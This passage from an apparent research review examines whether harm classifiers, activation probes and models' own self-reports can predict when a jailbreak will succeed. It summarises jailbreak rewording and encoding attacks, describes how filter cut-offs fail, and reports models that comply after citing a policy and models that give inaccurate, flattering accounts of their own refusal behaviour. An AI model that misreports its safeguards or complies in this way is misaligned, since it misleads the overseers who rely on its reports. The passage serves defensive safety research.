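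Some harmful goals are also milder than others, and a model might both score them lower and answer them more readily. The results for the plain requests fit this explanation, with an outcome AUROC of 0.128, although only five of those requests succeeded. Mildness can't explain everything, because a low score on the reworded version was still associated with success after the researchers controlled for the score of the plain version.

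Luo and colleagues hypothesise that rewording weakens the features that a harm detector relies on and separately changes whatever governs compliance. Across Llama's 1,024 attention heads, those that best ranked harmful intent tended to be the worst at ranking outcomes, with a correlation of −0.85. The researchers conclude that most of this pattern is a mechanical result of the overall reversal, rather than a sign that different heads handle harm and compliance, because a simulation without such specialisation gave an average correlation of −0.71.

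### A filter based on the harm score

The reversal matters because a developer might use such a score to block requests. Luo and colleagues set a cut-off meant to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts, and it flagged 5.7 percent when checked on other harmless prompts. They applied the same cut-off to the 100 reworded harmful requests.

| | Failures | Successes | Total | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
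| All requests | 73 | 27 | 100 | 27.0% |
| Blocked | 31 | 4 | 35 | 11.4% |
| Admitted | 42 | 23 | 65 | 35.4% |

The filter blocks 42 percent of the requests that Llama would have refused anyway and only 15 percent of those it would have answered. A harmful request that passes the filter is therefore more likely to succeed than an unchecked one.

The contrast is sharper at a lower cut-off, which flags 11.1 percent of harmless prompts. The filter then blocks 59 failures and 8 successes, and 19 of the 33 requests it lets through (58 percent) succeed.

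The filter still reduces the number of harmful answers, from 27 to 23 at the higher cut-off and to 19 at the lower one. Blocking 5.7 percent of all requests at random would prevent one or two of the 27 harmful answers, while the filter prevents four at the higher cut-off. The higher success rate among admitted requests also depends on looking only at harmful requests. When Luo and colleagues mixed in an equal number of harmless requests, the rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher with the filter than with random blocking, compared with 8.4 points when all requests were harmful.

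The reversed ranking also explains only some of the successes that the filter misses. Luo and colleagues attribute about half of them to prompts that would have passed without rewording, and about a quarter to the general drop in scores that rewording causes. They attribute the rest, about five requests, to the reversed ranking. At the lower cut-off, the reversed ranking accounts for about half of the missed successes.

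A filter that exploited the reversal by blocking requests with low harm scores would block harmless requests first, because they tend to have the lowest scores. This would happen even though the reversed score would have an outcome AUROC of 0.78 among the reworded harmful requests.

### Cut-offs on unfamiliar data

A filter can also fail because its cut-off no longer suits the data. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.8, two harmless ones score 0.3 and 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.5. If a new style of writing halves every score, the harmful requests score 0.45 and 0.4 and the harmless ones 0.15 and 0.1. The harmful requests still rank above the harmless ones, but the filter misses both because they now score below the cut-off.

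Luo and colleagues tested for this on new data, checking only whether their score still detected harmful intent. They measured the effect of the cut-off with F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The last column shows the result after they reset the cut-off using some labelled examples from the new data.

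| Test data | AUROC | F1, original cut-off | F1, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

They conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. The WildJailbreak results support this most clearly, because F1 fell much further than AUROC. On the translations, the ranking worsened almost as much as F1, and for Chinese a new threshold did not help.

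Even the WildJailbreak result is partly due to the share of harmful requests in the data, which affects F1. When Luo and colleagues gave harmful and harmless requests equal weight, the cut-off that worked best on the original data achieved an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 for the best possible cut-off.

The problem is bigger for a developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms. When the researchers set a cut-off to flag 1 percent of familiar harmless prompts, it caught 3 percent of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak. A cut-off chosen for that dataset would have caught 25 percent at the same false-alarm rate. On the JailbreakBench requests in the filter example, the 1 percent cut-off was above every score, so the filter would have blocked nothing.

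More drastic changes also destroyed the ranking. When Luo and colleagues put both harmful and harmless requests into a simple code, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. When they encoded only the harmful requests, it was between 0.85 and 0.89. If a test encodes only the harmful requests, a detector can therefore score well just by detecting the code.

### Training on outcomes

A score trained to detect harm may predict outcomes poorly even if the model's internal activations contain the right information. To check this, Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention measurements, but labelled by whether Llama had given harmful help. They kept both versions of each goal together when dividing the data, so the classifier could not learn one version's outcome from the other.

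On reworded harmful requests, this classifier had an outcome AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the harm score. With randomly shuffled labels, its AUROC was about 0.50, so the method did not produce high scores by itself. Predicting from each template's success rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77, so the classifier had learned more than which templates work. When tested on a template left out of training, it had an AUROC of 0.875.

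This is the best evidence that a model contains information about which inputs it will fail on. A harm detector may miss this information because it was not trained to detect it.

The result needs the same caution as the reversal because it rests on the same 27 successes. With the second judge's 14 successes, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and the researchers could no longer tell whether the classifier captured any information beyond each template's success rate. Three of the five templates produced only two successes each, so the test on unfamiliar templates depends mainly on the other two.

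WildJailbreak is a harder test because its requests follow no fixed template. An outcome-trained classifier scored 0.725, compared with 0.651 for one based only on the words in each request, so the internal measurements added a little. The outcome-trained classifier was also trained on other WildJailbreak requests, so its score does not show that a classifier trained on the five templates would work on new kinds of request.

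Luo and colleagues report that if an outcome-trained filter blocked as many of the reworded harmful requests as the harm filter, only 4 of the 65 it admitted (about 6 percent) would succeed, compared with 23 for the harm filter. This comparison doesn't count harmless requests that would be wrongly blocked. A classifier that has learned to recognise requests the model will answer might flag many harmless ones, because the model answers nearly all of those too.

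### New kinds of attack

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether probes could predict an attack's success across a much wider range of attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained the probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. On attack methods that also appeared in the probes' training data, accuracy was more than 80 percent for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70 percent for a Qwen and a Gemma model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

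The researchers then took the ten most successful attack methods and left out one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method was often worse than chance, and the averages were mostly under 70 percent. The exception was the Mistral model, which had no safety fine-tuning. More complex probes had the same difficulty as linear ones. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different internal features, but say their probes may have missed a common feature.

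This seems to contradict the AUROC of 0.875 that Luo and colleagues report for an unfamiliar template, especially as both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. The main difference is probably what each study counts as unfamiliar. The five templates all surround a request with a few sentences of ordinary English, so a new one resembles the others. The 35 methods include altered spelling and long series of examples, and what a probe learns from one may not help it much with another. Luo and colleagues do not claim that their classifier would work on entirely different attacks.

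The high accuracy on familiar methods may also come partly from a shortcut. In the Mistral model, one method succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the typical method. A probe could predict many outcomes by recognising the method and learning how often it works, which would not help with a new method. Luo and colleagues compared their classifier with the templates' success rates to rule out this explanation.

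The two studies also use different measures. Kirch and colleagues report accuracy, so a probe that ranked new attacks fairly well could still score poorly if its cut-off was in the wrong place. This could explain some of the drop, but it is less likely to explain accuracy below chance, which suggests that some probes ranked the attacks in reverse order.

The failures Kirch and colleagues found are more relevant to safety gaps on ordinary-looking requests. The conversations Ren and colleagues used contain no template or altered spelling for a probe to recognise, and they differ from all the attacks in both studies. Neither study tested whether a probe can predict failures under natural distribution shift.

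Signals in one model may also help predict failures in another. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that a released model's hidden states contain information about which attacks will also work on models fine-tuned from it.

### Combining predictions of harm and compliance

A filter that blocks only the requests a model would wrongly answer has to know both whether a request is harmful and whether the model will comply. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, trained a separate probe for each and multiplied the results:

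P(harmful answer) = P(request is harmful) × P(model complies).

With a cut-off of 0.5, the method might treat four requests like this:

| Request | Harmful | Model complies | Product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Admit |
| Harmful, reworded | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | Block |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 | Admit |
| Harmful, but looks harmless | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | Admit |

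Letting the plainly worded request through does no damage, because the model will refuse it anyway. The last request is the problem, because the low estimate of harm outweighs the probe's correct estimate of compliance. If the requests that succeed tend to look less harmful, as they did in Luo and colleagues' tests, multiplying the two estimates will miss some of the most important cases.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the combined prediction reached an F1 above 0.85 before the model began its reply. A single probe trained to predict harmful answers directly scored at least four points lower. Han and colleagues designed the method after plotting hidden states in two dimensions. In the later layers, the boundary between harmful and harmless requests was nearly at right angles to the boundary between refused and answered ones. This fits the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues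 found.

Han and colleagues used the prediction to switch on extra refusal training only when a harmful answer seemed likely. This lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama answered on SORRY-Bench from 58.1 to 6.6 percent. Its score for answering harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 73.5 to 62.5, but it fell to 36.5 when the refusal training was always on. The refusal training used instructions from SORRY-Bench, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of requests.

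The probes worked best where the model already refused reliably and were least accurate in the categories of harm where it complied most often, which is where a developer would most need a warning. Environmental crime, financial advice and the promotion of religion were among the hardest categories for the probes. They also missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones.

### Predictions after the model starts to write

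Whether a model will refuse or comply is sometimes still undecided when it finishes reading a request. In an experiment in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), three models each answered a single reworded request 100 times. All three sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

Chance in the model's answers limits how well any prediction from the request alone can do. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests succeed 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time. A predictor that scored each request by its exact chance of success would rank the success above the failure in 64 percent of success-failure pairs and tie in 32 percent. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.80. An AUROC below 1 may therefore reflect this chance rather than a weakness in the predictor.

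A model's behaviour is easier to predict once it has written a few tokens. In some of the models tested in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a linear probe could detect the outcome from internal states during the reply. Han and colleagues raised the F1 of their combined prediction for Llama above 0.90 by estimating compliance after three tokens. Their probe for harmful requests was much less accurate at that point, so they used its estimate from before the reply.

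A reasoning model's chain of thought allows more time for a prediction. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Training on mathematics and science had weakened the models' refusals, so they answered many harmful requests that were not disguised. All the test requests were harmful, so a predictor could not succeed just by detecting harm.

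The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from the reasoning and compared them with predictors based on the written text. The table gives each method's F1 score for identifying the requests that a model with 7 billion parameters will handle safely.

| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the overall rate | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
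| Best trained text classifier | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

In a smaller test, seven graduate students who read the reasoning also did worse than the probe. The reasoning can mislead readers because a model sometimes writes that a request is illegal and then answers it.

The probe's advantage shows that hidden states contain information about the outcome that is hard to get from the text. Chan and colleagues trained and tested each probe on requests from the same collection, so their results do not show whether the probes would work on unfamiliar requests. They also did not study reasoning models that had received further safety training.

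They also measured how early the prediction becomes possible. F1 was about 0.50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 0.75 and 0.80 by the end. They judge that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably. For these models, the request gives some warning of a harmful answer, but much of the useful information appears only as the model reasons.

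## Whether a model can report its own weak points

A probe may be able to predict a harmful answer from a model's hidden states even if the model can't produce the same warning. A person's body constantly adjusts their blood pressure, and a cuff can measure it, but the person can't state the figure. Similarly, information that shapes a model's answers may be missing from the model's descriptions of itself. The classifiers that Luo and colleagues trained on outcomes show only that an outside program can extract some information.

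A model that could report its own weak points would be very useful, because a developer could ask it about kinds of request nobody had tested. To count as recognising its weak points, the model would have to predict which harmful requests it will wrongly answer. The overall accuracy of its predictions does not measure this ability. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests but predicts that it will refuse all of them, its predictions are 95 percent accurate and identify none of the five failures.

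The model would also have to predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer can. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with special access to its internal state should do better than another model given the same information. If the observer does equally well, the prediction could come from the request itself or from general knowledge of chatbots. Finally, the predictions would have to hold on requests unlike those in the model's training, since the model may have learned how it treats familiar ones.

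### Associations and self-recognition

In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o a harmful goal and had it name people and things connected with that goal. GPT-4o could do this because it had learned the associations in pre-training. It then used them to write questions for all six target models. This shows that GPT-4o knows facts about the world. It does not show that models know their own weak points, although the title suggests that they do, because the researchers did not ask GPT-4o which questions it would answer when it should refuse.

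GPT-4o drafts each conversation by writing both sides, using its own answers in place of the target's. When GPT-4o is also the target, this step comes closer to self-prediction, because the model is in effect predicting its own replies. The prewritten questions succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against any other model, but GPT-4o may just be easier to mislead, and no other model wrote questions for comparison.

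The same questions also worked on other companies' models, which suggests that the models share weaknesses, but a model doesn't need self-knowledge to exploit them. A pupil may know which trick questions most of the class would get wrong without knowing which ones he would get wrong himself.

### A policy cited before compliance

Ren and colleagues also noticed a conflict in the chain of thought of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies. The text first mentioned following OpenAI's content policies and then listed the steps for fulfilling the harmful request. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt that written reasoning faithfully reflects how a model reaches its answer.

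The pattern shows that the model had the policy available when it composed its answer, so ignorance of the rule can't explain the failure. But the model may not have judged that this request broke the rule, since a reasoning model might mention the policy whenever a subject sounds sensitive, even before harmless answers. Ren and colleagues give an example but do not count how often the policy appears before refusals, harmful answers and harmless answers. Even if the model did judge the request harmful, it might still have expected to refuse it. The pattern is probably not unique to o1-preview, since *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes other models that reason their way into complying.

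### Models altered to comply

A model's statements about a harmful request usually agree with its behaviour, which makes the two hard to study separately. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) separated them by using three methods to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Imitation training taught the models to copy harmful answers. Reward training let them write their own answers and reinforced the harmful ones. Erasure removed the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done. All the altered models scored close to the maximum on a five-point scale of harmfulness.

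The researchers then had the models judge harmful requests instead of answering them. The models assessed how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. In a separate test, the models answered the requests after being told to consider whether answering would be unsafe. The last two columns give the harmfulness score without and with this instruction.

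| Alteration | Judgement of harmful requests | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | Close to the original model | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 |
| Imitation training | Much worse | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 |
| Erasure | Worse in Qwen, close to the original in Llama | Moderate drop | Larger drop |

The reward-trained models answered requests that they also said a safe assistant should refuse. This is strong evidence that a model can recognise harm and still comply. The reflection instruction stopped the Qwen version from giving harmful help, so this model could act on its judgement when prompted to.

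Kabir and Tiganj conclude that imitation training destroys the awareness of harm that reflection depends on, and they describe reflection's effect on imitation-trained models as negligible. That description fits Qwen but not Llama, whose score fell by 2.4 points after imitation training and by 2.3 after reward training. Imitation training also damaged Llama more generally, cutting its score on the GSM8K school mathematics test from 76.9 to 2.4 percent, and its poor judgements of harm may be part of that damage. The comparison between methods is uncertain because the researchers used a learning rate a hundred times higher for imitation training than for reward training and did not report repeated training runs.

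The models were less accurate at describing themselves than at judging requests. Kabir and Tiganj asked the models whether they were more likely than a typical safe assistant to comply with harmful requests. The reward-trained and erased versions of Qwen said they were equally or less likely to comply, and the imitation-trained version gave no direct answer. The altered Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse, and most denied that later training had changed them.

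The unaltered, reward-trained and erased versions of Llama all answered that they were more likely to comply. These answers seemed more candid, but they don't reflect the alteration, because the unaltered version gave the same one. All three also answered that they were highly likely to refuse, which contradicts the first answer. Kabir and Tiganj print representative answers instead of measuring self-description across many answers, so this part of the study is only illustrative.

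A model may judge requests well but describe itself badly. This is because pre-training text explains at length what a safe assistant should do, while predicting what this particular model will do requires information about its own altered parameters.

Training can improve some self-reports without making a model safer. After reward training, models claimed to have taken actions they could not perform, and they invented details about things that do not exist. Fifty more training steps that rewarded admitting such limits reduced how often Llama invented details from 97 to 2 percent, but the model still complied with most harmful requests.

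### Stated rules and actual refusals

Unaltered models also misdescribe their refusals. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policy on each of 45 categories of harm and then, in fresh conversations, gave them harmful requests from each category. The table compares the share of categories in which a model claimed to refuse every request with the share of requests it actually refused.

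| Model | Categories with claimed total refusal | Plain requests refused | Reworded requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 44% | 94% | 75% |

The two models with the most sweeping claims refused the smallest shares of requests, though four models are too few to establish a link. A developer who relied on DeepSeek's stated policies would not have known how badly it handled reworded requests. The reasoning model, o4-mini, refused far more often, but it gave no policy clear enough to test for 29 percent of the categories.

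The refusal rates are probably too low because Mittal's keyword search counted any substantial answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, even if it was garbled or evasive. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the unclear cases and classified the stated policies, although it was also one of the models under test. A stated policy describes how a model should behave, which may not match the model's best forecast of what it will do.

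### Predictions about individual requests

A fairer test is whether a model can predict its response to a specific request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave each model the same request in a new conversation where it couldn't see its prediction. The requests ranged from safe to clearly harmful, and each had three wordings. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct, first overall and then by how often the model refused the request.

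| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Refused 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Refused 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Refused 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

Accuracy mixes two things that Gondil measures separately: how well a model tells its refusals from its answers, and whether it leans towards predicting one of them. The first is

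d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it predicted it would refuse. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Hit and false-alarm rates of 84 and 16 percent give a d′ of about 2, and so do rates of 98 and 50 percent. If the model refuses half the requests, its accuracy is 84 percent in the first case but 74 percent in the second, where it predicts refusal too often. Llama's d′ of 3.29 was as good as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but Llama also predicted it would refuse many requests that it answered.

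Of these accuracy figures, only Sonnet 4.5's is clearly better than a simple rule would achieve. Gondil assigned every request to one of five levels of harm, and the models refused 0.3 percent of the borderline requests and 57 percent of those labelled "likely harmful". If they also answered everything milder and refused everything clearly harmful, a rule that predicted refusal for the two most harmful levels and an answer for the rest would be right about 93 percent of the time, without consulting any model. This is a rough estimate because refusal rates vary between models.

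The requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers are more informative. With three wordings, such a request usually gets the same response to two of them, and always predicting the more common response would be right about 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 and Llama did about as well as that or worse. The Claude models did somewhat better, but each had fewer than 40 such requests. (Gondil infers from the near absence of requests refused half the time that models have sharp boundaries, but three responses can hardly produce a rate near one half.)

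In 60 of its 63 wrong predictions, Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse a request that it then answered, which is the kind of error that matters most for safety gaps. Its error rate was highest on the "likely harmful" requests. The study does not show how many of these answers were harmful, because it classified responses only by whether the model refused. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell sharply, to 56.8 percent, when only complete refusals counted, because it often declines part of a request and helps with the rest.

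Stated confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for the two Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 reported the highest confidence for 85 percent of its predictions and was right on 98.3 percent of those. Sonnet 4 reported it for 65 percent and was right on 96.4 percent of those. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed little when its confidence was high. Llama was right only 76.3 percent of the time when most confident, which was below its overall accuracy.

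Gondil did not test whether the models could predict one another's refusals. If GPT-5.2 could predict Claude's refusals as well as Claude can, the high scores would reflect a shared sense of which requests chatbots refuse. The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests. Its clearly harmful requests came from AdvBench, a set that had been public since 2023, and none were long conversations like those Ren and colleagues used.

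### Comparison with an outside observer

The best evidence that a model can know something about itself that an observer can't learn comes from much simpler behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

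The advantage disappeared when the question was more like refusal and asked whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent. The models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally simulating the start of its answer. If so, a refusal might be fairly easy to predict, because it usually shows in the first few words, but harm that appears late in a long answer would be harder to predict.

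Newer studies find less evidence that models have special access to their own behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark from prompts about mathematics, coding, safety and fairness. One task asks whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence would not affect their answer to a simple sum, but it affected the answer in at least nine of ten trials. Training improved such predictions in three open models. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama could, but another pair of models did show an advantage in predicting themselves. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself or another model.

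*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made the broadest comparison, covering 12 models and nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who is wrong. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, then measured the correlation between its predictions and its actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

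| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

The last three rows all rely on the exact test questions. Models described themselves no more accurately than they described AI agents in general, and other models' descriptions of themselves fitted a given model better than its own did. The larger, more recent models were not clearly more accurate. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent.

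These results concern rates of behaviour across many situations, so a model might still be able to predict its response to a single request. But they make it risky to accept a model's assurance that it would refuse. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from text how AI assistants usually behave, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

Training that does reward this has so far produced narrow gains. The models that Binder and colleagues trained did not consistently improve on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to their training tasks. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and found no broad transfer to other kinds of behaviour. The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.
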